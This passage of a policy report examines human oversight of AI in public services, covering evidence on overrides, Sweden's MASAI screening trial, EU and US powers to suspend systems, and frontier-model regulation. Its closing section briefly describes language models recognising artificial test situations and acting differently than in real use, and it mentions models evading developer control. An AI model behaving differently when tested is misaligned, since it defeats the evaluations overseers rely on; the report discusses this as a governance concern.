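The override formula implies that people corrected at least 63 percent of the AI's mistakes in the bird task, where errors fell from 27 to 10 percent. In the hotel review task, errors rose to 31 percent. If people corrected 40 percent of the AI's mistakes there, they must also have overturned about 20 percent of its correct answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

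Agencies usually buy software for tasks where they expect it to outperform their staff. Human overrides are least likely to help with those tasks, which weakens the argument for oversight.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found a similar pattern in real bail decisions by American judges, who could override an algorithm's recommendations. When they did so, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. The other 10 percent did better on both accuracy and fairness, apparently because they made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. An average across all overseers can therefore hide a few whose overrides improve decisions.

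People don't always take good advice from an AI model. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is far behind current models, so these scores are out of date. Physicians may still have the same difficulty with newer models, because they still have to recognise when a model that disagrees with them is right.

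### From better outcomes to an acceptable system

If all three premises hold and overseers reduce 80 errors to 76, the system is slightly better, but nobody has shown that 76 errors are acceptable. The conclusion that oversight is enough doesn't follow from the fact that it helps, because none of the premises specifies how much help is needed.

Green thinks this gap is harmful because a promise of oversight lets an agency justify adopting a faulty algorithm that it might otherwise have rejected. The EDPS adds that organisations may skip thorough testing if they expect staff to catch any errors. In the housing case, the company could delay correcting its income projection on the grounds that a caseworker looks at every refusal.

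Supporters of mandatory oversight can reasonably reply that an average detection rate of 40 percent may combine a low rate for subtle errors with a very high rate for absurd ones. If a software update made the system refuse everybody, caseworkers would probably notice the same day. Experiments with plausible mistakes provide little evidence about how well people catch such failures, and catching them could justify the cost of oversight even if ordinary overrides achieve nothing. Corrêa and colleagues also note that the extra safeguard seems preferable from a regulator's point of view, despite the known objections.

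This reply supports having somebody watch the system. It doesn't show that a caseworker's approval makes a high error rate tolerable, though agencies tend to use it to argue that.

### The Swedish mammography trial

MASAI, a randomised trial of AI in Sweden's breast-screening programme, is the best counterexample to pessimism about human oversight. Researchers assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard practice, in which two radiologists read every examination. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The counts of women, recalls and cancers found at screening come from Healio's *AI-supported breast cancer screening increases detection rate, reduces workload* (2025).

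| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers with only 83 more recalls. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was the same in both groups. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent.

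The rise in sensitivity looks slightly better than it is. Sensitivity here is the share of cancers found at screening, out of those found at screening and those that appeared later. About 82 cancers appeared later with AI and 93 without. If 93 had appeared in both groups, sensitivity with AI would still have been about 78 percent, so most of the gain comes from finding more cancers at screening. The difference in later cancers could be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers found might never have caused harm, and the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths.

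MASAI also had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught. ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, did test AI alone. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone found 0.98 times as many. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the radiologist's contribution to detection may have been small.

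Still, MASAI shows, on a large scale and with real patients, that a well-designed combination of people and AI can outperform skilled people working without AI. Several features of its workflow could explain this result.

The AI's risk score determined how many radiologists read each examination. Two read those with the highest score, and one read the rest. In an earlier analysis of the trial, the 1.2 percent of examinations flagged as extra high risk contained 55.7 percent of the cancers found in the AI group, according to Springer Medicine. Among the lowest-risk examinations, radiologists read 5,000 mammograms to find one cancer. Having one radiologist read these instead of two saved a lot of time with little downside.

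The radiologists made the final decision, but Healthcare in Europe reports that the researchers told them to recall the women with the highest 1 percent of risk scores unless the flag was an obvious false positive. That rule makes it harder for a radiologist to dismiss a correct warning on a hunch. When the AI couldn't produce a score, which happened in 0.8 percent of cases, two radiologists read the examination.

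Checking the AI also took little work, because it marked a specific area of the image for a radiologist to judge. Sánchez suggests that this is why AI has helped in mammography and colonoscopy but not in open-ended diagnosis, where checking an answer takes about as much work as reaching one. He presents this as a hypothesis, and no trial has tested it directly.

Finally, a patient recalled after screening gets more tests, not treatment. If the AI and the radiologist were both wrong to recall her, the next test will usually reveal the error. By contrast, a decision to refuse someone housing is reviewed only if the applicant appeals.

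The trial tested all of these features together, so their separate effects are unknown. The division of labour and the low-effort checks seem the most likely explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although that comparison was exploratory.

Unlike the present product, housing software designed on the same principles would flag any payslip that seemed inconsistent with the others and send files with irregular income to two caseworkers. It wouldn't recommend refusals, and a caseworker would have to work out an applicant's yearly income from the documents before refusing them.

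### Remedies and the evidence for them

Some of the better evidence supports asking people to judge a case before they see the AI's output. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD read the images without seeing the AI's result. Examinations with a high AI score went to a joint discussion even if no radiologist had flagged them. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment with 199 people in which designs that made people think before accepting advice reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, although participants liked those designs less.

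The remedy takes time, because the caseworker has to decide the whole case himself. The agency can't save time by giving him only the recommended refusals, since he would soon guess that the software had recommended refusal. Deciding 2,800 cases recommended for refusal each year, mixed with as many recommended for approval, would take 1,120 hours at twelve minutes a case, and the agency has budgeted 1,000 hours.

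Airport security has long used planted errors. Software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. Planting errors should help because people often miss rare things, and planting makes errors less rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people missed 7 percent of targets when targets appeared in half of the images and 30 percent when targets appeared in 1 percent. It is unknown whether planting errors works as well for benefit files as for X-rays.

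Planted errors also measure the detection rate more directly than any other remedy, but the agency would need to plant many of them. If caseworkers caught 20 of 50, the estimate would be 40 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 26 to 55 percent. That range includes the break-even rate of 34.5 percent, so the agency couldn't tell whether its oversight helped or harmed. It would need about 300 planted files to rule out the break-even rate.

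Monitoring override rates takes far fewer resources, but an agency learns much less from it. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95 percent of cases, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). That figure is a good reason to investigate, but it can't show whether the officers were deferring to the tool or agreeing with it.

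In the earlier example, overseers who corrected 40 percent of errors and overturned 3 percent of correct outputs made about 60 overrides in 1,000 cases and ended with 76 errors. With the same number of overrides, they would have ended with about 130 errors if they had picked the cases at random, and 20 if every override had been correct. The override rate is 6 percent in all three cases, so it can't show how well overseers catch errors. To find that out from overrides, an agency has to re-decide a sample of them and count how many were right.

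Limits on caseload are sensible but almost untested. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green telling the *Financial Times* that overseers are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. The Polish advisers had the same complaint. None of this shows how many more errors a caseworker would catch with 40 files a day instead of 80.

The evidence that training and explanations help people catch errors is weaker than their popularity suggests. In one trial, 44 physicians who had each had 20 hours of AI training still reasoned less accurately when a model gave them wrong suggestions. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may have helped somewhat. The EDPS notes research suggesting that letting people experience a system's failures during training reduces automation bias, which would be a better use of training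 time than lectures. In Wilson's experiment, bias fell by 13 percent when participants first took a test designed to reveal their unconscious biases.

Explanations can even do harm. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, wrong antidepressant recommendations lowered accuracy when they came with easily understood explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations in their 2024 analysis. Their 2026 analysis links explanations to larger gains over people working alone, so newer systems may give better explanations, but it doesn't show that the explanations helped anyone spot a wrong answer.

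Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review both justifications, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This process would replace the individual overseer as the main safeguard.

No government seems to have tested the whole proposal, so the case for it is indirect: because human oversight often fails, someone should check that it works before relying on it. Public review might attract little interest in a small town, and it would delay useful systems as well as bad ones. The EDPS, discussing a related proposal, warns that institutional checks of this kind may fail where the organisation's own norms are biased.

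The evidence requirement looks practical even without the public vote. The housing agency already has 560 old files in which the software recommended refusal, along with the right answers. It could give the files to caseworkers who don't know those answers, under normal time pressure. Suppose they reversed 24 of the 60 wrong refusals and 15 of the 500 right ones. They would have caught 40 percent of the wrong refusals, which is above the break-even detection rate of 25 percent for those files, so their oversight would pass.

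Caseworker review would still leave 36 eligible people without their benefit. Fixing the income projection would leave about 35 without it, even before caseworkers reviewed any files. An agency that had to publish both figures would struggle to justify relying on caseworkers instead of demanding the fix.

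## Powers to restrict, suspend and withdraw a system

A housing agency that discovers the faulty income projection has to decide whether to keep using the software until the company fixes it. In general, an overseer can halt a running system, a deployer can suspend its use, a provider can correct or recall it, a regulator can restrict it or take it off the market, and a legislature or court can forbid it. The table shows how these five powers apply to the housing software in an EU country.

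| Who acts | What triggers it | How fast it works | Decisions already made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer halts the system | Anything that looks wrong | Minutes | Stand, though the agency can hold unsent letters |
| Agency suspends use | Reason to think that normal use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" | Stand unless the agency reopens them or applicants appeal |
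| Company corrects, disables or recalls the software | Reason to think that it breaks the AI Act | Immediately | Stand; the company can't change them |
| Regulator restricts or withdraws it | A finding that it breaks the Act or is dangerous | An investigation of no fixed length, then up to 15 working days | Stand |
| Legislature or court forbids it | A new law or a lawsuit | Usually years | Depends on the law or judgment |

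Stopping the software prevents new wrongful refusals but doesn't reverse those already made. None of the AI Act's provisions on suspension, correction or withdrawal requires an agency to reopen earlier decisions.

The Act does deal with outputs produced before a system is stopped when police use face recognition. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, police who start live face recognition in an emergency must request authorisation within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, the police must stop at once and delete all the results. Deletion would be the wrong remedy for a rejected housing applicant, who may need the record to prove what went wrong.

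### Overseers, deployers and providers in the EU

The stop button in Article 14 must bring a high-risk system "to a halt in a safe state", according to the European Commission's consolidated text. A factory robot is usually safe once it stops moving, but benefit software that stops halfway through a batch could leave people without a decision or a payment. For the housing agency, a safe state would probably mean that no refusal letters go out, unfinished applications return to the caseworkers, and existing payments continue. The agency also has to decide who may press the button, since a caseworker who can ignore one score may not be allowed to switch off the software for the whole office.

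Article 26(5) requires the agency to suspend a system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The Act borrows its definition of risk from EU product law, which covers only dangers beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose, so an ordinary error rate doesn't trigger the duty.

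The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights recognises a right to housing assistance, and wrongly refusing 15 percent of eligible irregular earners seems unacceptable. But a programme head with a backlog might point to the 4 percent average and keep the system running. That would be harder to justify if the agency had set a limit for each group before launch.

If the company has reason to consider that its software breaks the Act, Article 20 requires it to immediately bring the software into line, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, and to tell the affected deployers. Under the Act, withdrawal keeps a system from reaching new customers, while recall takes it out of service where customers already use it. If the company only withdrew the housing software, agencies that had already bought it could keep using it.

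If one agency discovers a problem and the company accepts that something is wrong, the two articles together could lead to a warning for all the other agencies. Neither article will apply to housing software before December 2027.

### Regulators and bans

If the company does nothing, the market surveillance authority can act under the European Commission's *Article 79*. It must evaluate the system if it has sufficient reason to suspect a risk. If it finds a breach, it orders the company or the agency to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the recipient doesn't comply, the authority must take provisional measures, which can include banning the system from its national market.

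Other countries' authorities and the Commission then have three months to object. If none of them does, the measure counts as justified, and the other authorities must take appropriate restrictive measures too. If any of them objects, the Commission has six months from the original notification to decide whether the measure is justified. For practices that Article 5 bans, these periods are 30 and 60 days.

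Three further articles deal with special cases:

- Article 80 covers systems that a provider has wrongly classified as not high-risk.
- Article 82 lets an authority act against a system that complies with the Act but is dangerous anyway. It would be useful if the housing company had done all its paperwork correctly and the software still refused the wrong people.
- Article 83 covers missing formalities, such as a CE mark or a database entry. The authority first gives the provider time to put them right.

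An applicant can complain to the authority, which must take her complaint into account in its surveillance work. The complaint could lead to an investigation, but it won't overturn the decision to refuse her.

The bans in Article 5 apply however well a system performs. Besides social scoring and emotion recognition at work, they cover harmful manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, crime prediction based solely on profiling, untargeted scraping of face images, biometric sorting by traits such as race or religion, and most live face recognition by police. The housing software isn't on the list, but adding unrelated data could bring it closer to social scoring. An applicant who lost her benefit partly because of old parking fines might be able to argue that the software had become a social scoring system.

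According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, the 2026 amendments added two separate prohibitions, one on non-consensual sexual images and one on child sexual abuse material, which apply from 2 December 2026. Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that the European Parliament introduced them during negotiations and that the Commission's original proposal did not include them.

Sellers break the new rules if they design a tool for this purpose. They also break them if the tool lacks adequate safeguards and such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical changes. A company can therefore keep selling a general image generator if it adds safeguards that work.

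### Discontinuation under M-25-21

Under the US memorandum, the main reason an agency must stop using an AI system is non-compliance rather than danger. If a high-impact use lacks any of the seven minimum practices, the agency must "safely discontinue" it, even if the system works well. The Office of Management and Budget also requires agencies to have a plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that performs below an appropriate level, and to stop using it if they can't properly reduce the risk. The memorandum doesn't define an appropriate level or explain what makes a discontinuation safe.

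An agency can get a waiver from the rule if complying with a practice would, on balance, leave people's safety or rights at greater risk, or would be an "unacceptable impediment" to the agency's most important work. Only the chief AI officer can grant a waiver, and the officer can revoke it at any time. Agencies' compliance plans suggest that few expected to need waivers. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) reports that the Department of Labor and a small agency that supervises offenders anticipated none.

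Before the 3 April 2026 deadline, an agency could use a high-impact system without having finished the required work. FedScoop reported in January that immigration officers were using Mobile Fortify, an app that matches photographs of faces against a database, before its impact assessment was complete.

FedScoop reporters asked 28 federal agencies what they had done by the AI risk management deadline (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The table gives the main results.

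| Agency | Result |
|---|---|
| Labor | Paused or discontinued any use that fell short; lists one high-impact use |
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance fields for 90 deployed uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| State | Retired one use; gave no information on an appeal process for two others |
| NASA | Removed uses that fell short; had not finished the independent review of its one high-impact use |
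| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Did not reply and had posted no updated inventory |

The deadline had some effect, since agencies retired or paused systems. But reclassifying a system removes the duties without changing the software. On a literal reading of the rule, the NASA and Environmental Protection Agency uses should also have stopped, unless a waiver or another exemption covered them. The only waiver in use that FedScoop describes was for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. That tool didn't need a waiver, because the Energy Department had classified it as not high-impact.

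The reporting rules may explain why waivers are so rare. An agency must report every waiver to the Office of Management and Budget, but when it decides that a use isn't high-impact, it has to send the office its reasons only if asked.

Agencies were making such decisions before the deadline. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counts 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then determined were not. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 445 high-impact uses in the same year, so agencies exempted about one use for every four they classed as high-impact. Brookings also found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information about risk. Agencies compile these inventories themselves, and a blank field may mean only that an agency did not document a safeguard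 it has in place.

### Later inventories and audits

Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department had filled in most of the risk sections for its high-impact uses but had also weakened some entries. Customs and Border Protection reclassified an identity tool for travellers as not high-impact, gave no reason, and erased the risk information it had entered earlier. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence-plate reader that had been operational since September 2025 back to pilot status, which can exempt it from the minimum practices.

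The exemption is hard to defend for a tool that officers had already been using for months, unless ICE also cut back its use.

An agency can't apply a stop rule to systems it hasn't identified. The Small Business Administration told congressional auditors that its 21 listed AI uses were "either decommissioned, never deployed, or paused as of March 2025", according to FedScoop. Yet *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency's inspector general found it still had no process for identifying high-impact uses. The inspector general believed that a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans was high-impact, but managers disagreed, even though the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent.

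### How long systems ran before someone stopped them

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which averaged welfare recipients' yearly income to calculate debts, started in 2015. Government lawyers had warned the year before that averaging might be unlawful. In 2017 a tribunal member began ruling against individual debts. The department didn't appeal, so no court examined the method. The scheme kept sending notices to other recipients. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, just before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. In 2020 it promised to repay about A$720 million to some 370,000 people.

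Robodebt used simple arithmetic rather than AI, but the same could happen with the housing software. If the agency corrected each refusal overturned on appeal but never looked for a common cause, it could lose every appeal and still keep using the faulty projection. At 300 wrongful refusals a year, a four-year delay would result in 1,200.

Under legislation from 2014, the Dutch system SyRI combined records from several public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Civil society groups sued in 2018, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation violated the right to private life, largely because outsiders couldn't check how the system worked. The court didn't have to find that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone. That makes the case a useful model for applicants who suspect a fault but can't see the software, although two years is a long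 time to wait for a judgment.

In 2026, ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which rated from one to five how likely noncitizens were to abscond while their cases were pending. The agency had first deployed it in February 2019. ICE also retired a résumé-screening tool that it had deployed only in January.

| System | Start | Stop | Who forced it | Earlier decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 2015 | November 2019 | The government, facing a court case | Refunds from 2020 |
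| SyRI | 2014 | February 2020 | A court | The ruling concerned the legislation, not individual cases |
| Hurricane Score | February 2019 | Between January and July 2026 | Apparently the agency itself | No announced review |

The Hurricane Score may not have caused harm throughout its seven years of use. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop she guessed that it hadn't helped ICE as intended. Without a published reason for its withdrawal, outsiders can't tell whether ICE found errors, and the people the system scored can't tell whether to challenge a decision.

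### When nobody can do the work by hand

A power to stop a system is of little use if the agency can't work without that system. The housing agency has budgeted 1,000 hours for a year's applications and needs about 800 of them when it uses the software. Without it, caseworkers would need twelve minutes for every application, or 2,000 hours in total.

If the agency suspended the software for three months, it would receive 2,500 applications and caseworkers could decide 1,250 of them. Once the software returned, the agency would have only 200 spare hours a year, so clearing the other 1,250 would take another six months.

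A hospital could have the same problem. In Sweden's MASAI trial, AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent. A screening programme that cut its reading staff by the same share could read only 56 percent of its mammograms if the AI failed. The remaining staff might also have lost some skill, as the fall in unaided detection among Polish endoscopists suggests.

Some agencies are already short of staff. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". Rojas would let AI agents work without a person only with minimal privileges, continuous monitoring and strong risk management. Those conditions are sensible for security, but they don't provide anyone to take over the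 work, and an agency without enough staff to watch a system probably doesn't have enough to replace it.

This also weakens M-25-21's discontinuation rule. An agency that has dismissed its caseworkers could argue that proper human oversight is now an unacceptable impediment to its operations and waive the requirement. The chief AI officer should be reluctant to accept that argument, because the agency created the impediment.

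### What a usable stop needs

The agency needs a fallback that it has tried. Caseworkers could decide 5 percent of applications without the software throughout the year. That would keep them in practice and raise the total from 800 hours to about 860, still within the budget. It wouldn't provide enough staff for a full shutdown, so the agency would also need an agreement to borrow or hire trained people at short notice, or a rule for paying provisional benefits while applicants wait.

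Someone must have clear authority to suspend the system without waiting for a committee. A different person should preferably decide whether to restart it, because whoever ordered the stop may be under pressure to end it quickly.

The agency also needs its data, because caseworkers can't decide applications by hand if the payslips and payroll matches exist only inside the company's product. To reopen earlier refusals, the agency needs to know which version of the software scored each application and what it recommended. The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for this. If the agency found the error after a year and had kept only six months of logs, it would struggle to trace about 150 of the 300 people it had wrongly refused.

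Most of these powers have to be in the contract. M-25-21 recommends that agencies keep sufficient rights to their data and consider terms that prevent dependence on one vendor. The General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, has required a separate clause in AI contracts since 19 October 2026. A policy analyst quoted in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) called the clause a stronger foundation for safeguarding government data.

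Besides protecting data from misuse, the housing agency's contract should let it suspend the software without a penalty, return to an earlier version, and export its records in a usable format. It should also require the vendor to report promptly any faults that other customers find. A small town may not have the bargaining power to get all these terms. If it has to choose, the right to export records is probably the most important, because without its records the agency can't work by hand or find the people it has harmed.

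### When stopping does harm

Switching off a system that protects people puts them at risk. Langevin describes REACH VET, a Department of Veterans Affairs programme that uses predictive models to identify veterans at elevated risk of suicide so that clinicians can contact them. If the programme works, stopping it overnight over a missing document could lead to deaths. The Coast Guard's FLIR 280 HD, which Homeland Security retired in 2026, detected people in distress in the water. It isn't clear whether anything replaced it.

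M-25-21 allows a waiver where fulfilling a requirement would increase risks overall. Ireland's health service faced a similar trade-off in May 2021, when it shut down all its computer systems after a ransomware attack. The shutdown was probably right, because leaving the systems on could have let the attack spread further. But hospitals had to return to paper and cancel many patients' appointments, and recovery took about four months.

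The housing agency faces a less dramatic choice between leaving the software running and suspending it fully. Over three months, the software would wrongly refuse about 75 eligible people before any caseworker review, while a full suspension would leave 1,250 applicants waiting. An agency that sees only these two unattractive options will be tempted to do nothing.

A narrower restriction, covering only irregular earners, would work better. In the agency's test, they made up about 13 percent of eligible applicants but half of the wrongful refusals. If they make up the same share of all applications, caseworkers would have to decide about 330 of the 2,500 by hand and could use the software for the rest. That would take about 240 of the 250 hours available, so it would spare irregular earners the faulty projection without creating a backlog. The agency would have to identify them before the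 software scored their applications, but a simple comparison of monthly pay should be enough.

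## General-purpose models and AI agents in high-stakes work

The housing agency can restrict its scoring software because it knows what the software is for, who uses it and how often it is wrong. It may know none of this about a chatbot. Suppose the agency pays for a general-purpose model, an AI model with many different uses, so that staff can draft letters and look up rules. A caseworker pastes in an applicant's payslips and asks the chatbot whether to refuse her claim. It replies that her income seems to be over the limit, and he refuses the claim.

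### Why duties based on use fit badly

The chatbot's maker doesn't know that a caseworker is using it this way. The maker may have tested the model on mathematics, coding and resistance to misuse, but those tests don't measure the error rate for housing applicants with irregular earnings. Nor could the maker realistically test every use. If the model had 1,000 high-stakes uses and a thorough assessment of each cost €300,000, the maker would spend €300 million and still miss any use nobody had thought of.

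The agency could find out that caseworkers are using a chatbot, but it can't inspect the model, and the maker may update it at any time. The agency can test the chatbot from outside, but this is harder than testing scoring software because a chatbot's answer depends on how the question is phrased. "Is she over the limit?" and "Is there any reason to refuse her?" might produce different answers from the same payslips. If 40 caseworkers each word the question differently, a test on 2,000 old applications would produce 80,000 answers. The results would cover only those wordings and the current version of the model.

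Before any of that can happen, somebody has to notice the high-stakes use. Under the EU AI Act, an agency that formally adopted a chatbot for benefit decisions, a use its maker had excluded, would probably take on a provider's duties. The consequences are less clear if one caseworker asks the chatbot a question without approval. M-25-21 has a similar gap, because an agency can't list a use it doesn't know about.

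The agency can fix much of this itself. It could forbid eligibility questions in the general chatbot and build an approved tool with fixed instructions, a fixed model version and saved logs. It could then test that tool like any other high-stakes system. A ban alone would probably work less well, because caseworkers with backlogs could still use a chatbot on their own phones.

### Rules that attach to the model

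Some lawmakers also regulate the most powerful models, whatever people use them for. They mostly identify these models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶, and Illinois closely follows both states' definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

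A September 2025 draft of South Korea's implementing decree sets the threshold for "high-performance" AI at 10²⁶ operations, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026). Lee gives the figure in operations per second, a measure of computer speed, but it almost certainly refers to the total number of operations used in training.

A common estimate of training compute is 6ND, where N is the number of parameters the model uses to process each token (a word or part of a word) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 uses about 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek then built its R1 model on V3. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026)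 cites R1 as showing that further training can produce strong reasoning.

Compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, but a company can calculate it before training starts. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities justify it. Critics of the South Korean law want a standard that depends more on risk and performance, according to Lee.

| Rules | What the developer needs before release | Who sees it | Who can stop a release |
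|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Technical documentation, model evaluations, and an assessment and reduction of systemic risks | The Commission's AI Office | Nobody in advance; the Commission can later restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Risk assessment and reduction throughout the model's life, and a system for handling incidents | The science ministry | Nobody in advance; the ministry can order the company to correct a breach |
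| California | A safety framework and a transparency report on the new model | The public | Nobody; the attorney general can seek fines |
| New York, from 2027 | Much the same as California | The public and a state office | Nobody; the attorney general can seek fines |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Much the same, with a yearly outside audit from 2028 | The public and the auditor | Nobody; the attorney general can seek fines |
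| White House accord | Internal controls, with checks by an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | The company's board | The company |

None of these regimes makes a company wait for an official to approve its model, as the maker of a high-risk medical device must.

### The European Union and the three states

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, alongside a voluntary Code of Practice. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter send the AI Office a report on each model's risks, normally before release, but don't have to wait for a reply. If the office later doubts the report, the Commission can demand information, evaluate the model, order changes and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

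The Commission has started at the bottom of that scale. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about, for example, compute and test results. This request seems reasonable, because the AI Office has little basis for using its stronger powers if it can't check what companies report.

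AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarises the three state laws as relying on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's original text would also have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban was the closest any of the three laws came to a release test, but legislators dropped it when they made New York's law more like California's.

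Illinois instead added a yearly audit of the developer's compliance by an independent third party, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement begins a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A new model could be in use for months before an auditor examines it, because the audit isn't a condition of release. A developer might also pass by faithfully following a weak safety framework.

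Most of the Illinois duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The penalties are small for companies of this size. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of $500 million, and the maximum for later violations is $3 million, or 0.6 percent.

An audit's value also depends on its terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the evaluation group METR, disclose that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and that the company could veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers expect different terms in future. But readers need to know about the veto, because the company could have used it to block an unfavourable review.

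### The White House accord and federal testing

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX accepted a similar set of checks when their leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on the model during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. The accord creates no new legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding.

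The accord had no dates until December. Each company has now committed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards for the controls are due a month later, and by then the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could hire one on 31 December, release a model in January and still meet every deadline.

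The federal government also tests models before release, if the developer agrees. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports agreements that let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate unreleased models. An executive order in June then set up voluntary vetting for national security risks for up to a month before release, according to Newsday (2026). The administration finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to release it. Without the text, outsiders can't tell what the tests require or what happens if a model does badly.

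In June, the US government nevertheless applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress. The left-leaning think tank calls the move unprecedented. A newer version of Fable was available by November. The strongest US restriction on AI use this year therefore came from trade law rather than from any of the AI safety frameworks.

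None of this helps the housing applicant much. The state laws concern catastrophic risk. In California, that means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, and the harm must happen in certain ways, such as through help with weapons or a model that evades its developer's control. A chatbot could wrongly refuse 15 percent of eligible irregular earners and still fall far short of that definition. The EU's general duties are more useful to her, because a model's maker must give documentation to companies that build the model into their own products. But an agency whose staff only type questions into a chatbot isn't building a product, so it may not be entitled to the documentation.

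### Models that recognise tests

Pre-release evidence is reliable only if a model behaves in use as it did in the test. Scoring software almost always does when given the same inputs. A language model may detect signs that a situation is artificial, such as an unrealistically tidy applicant file, and respond differently than it would in real use.

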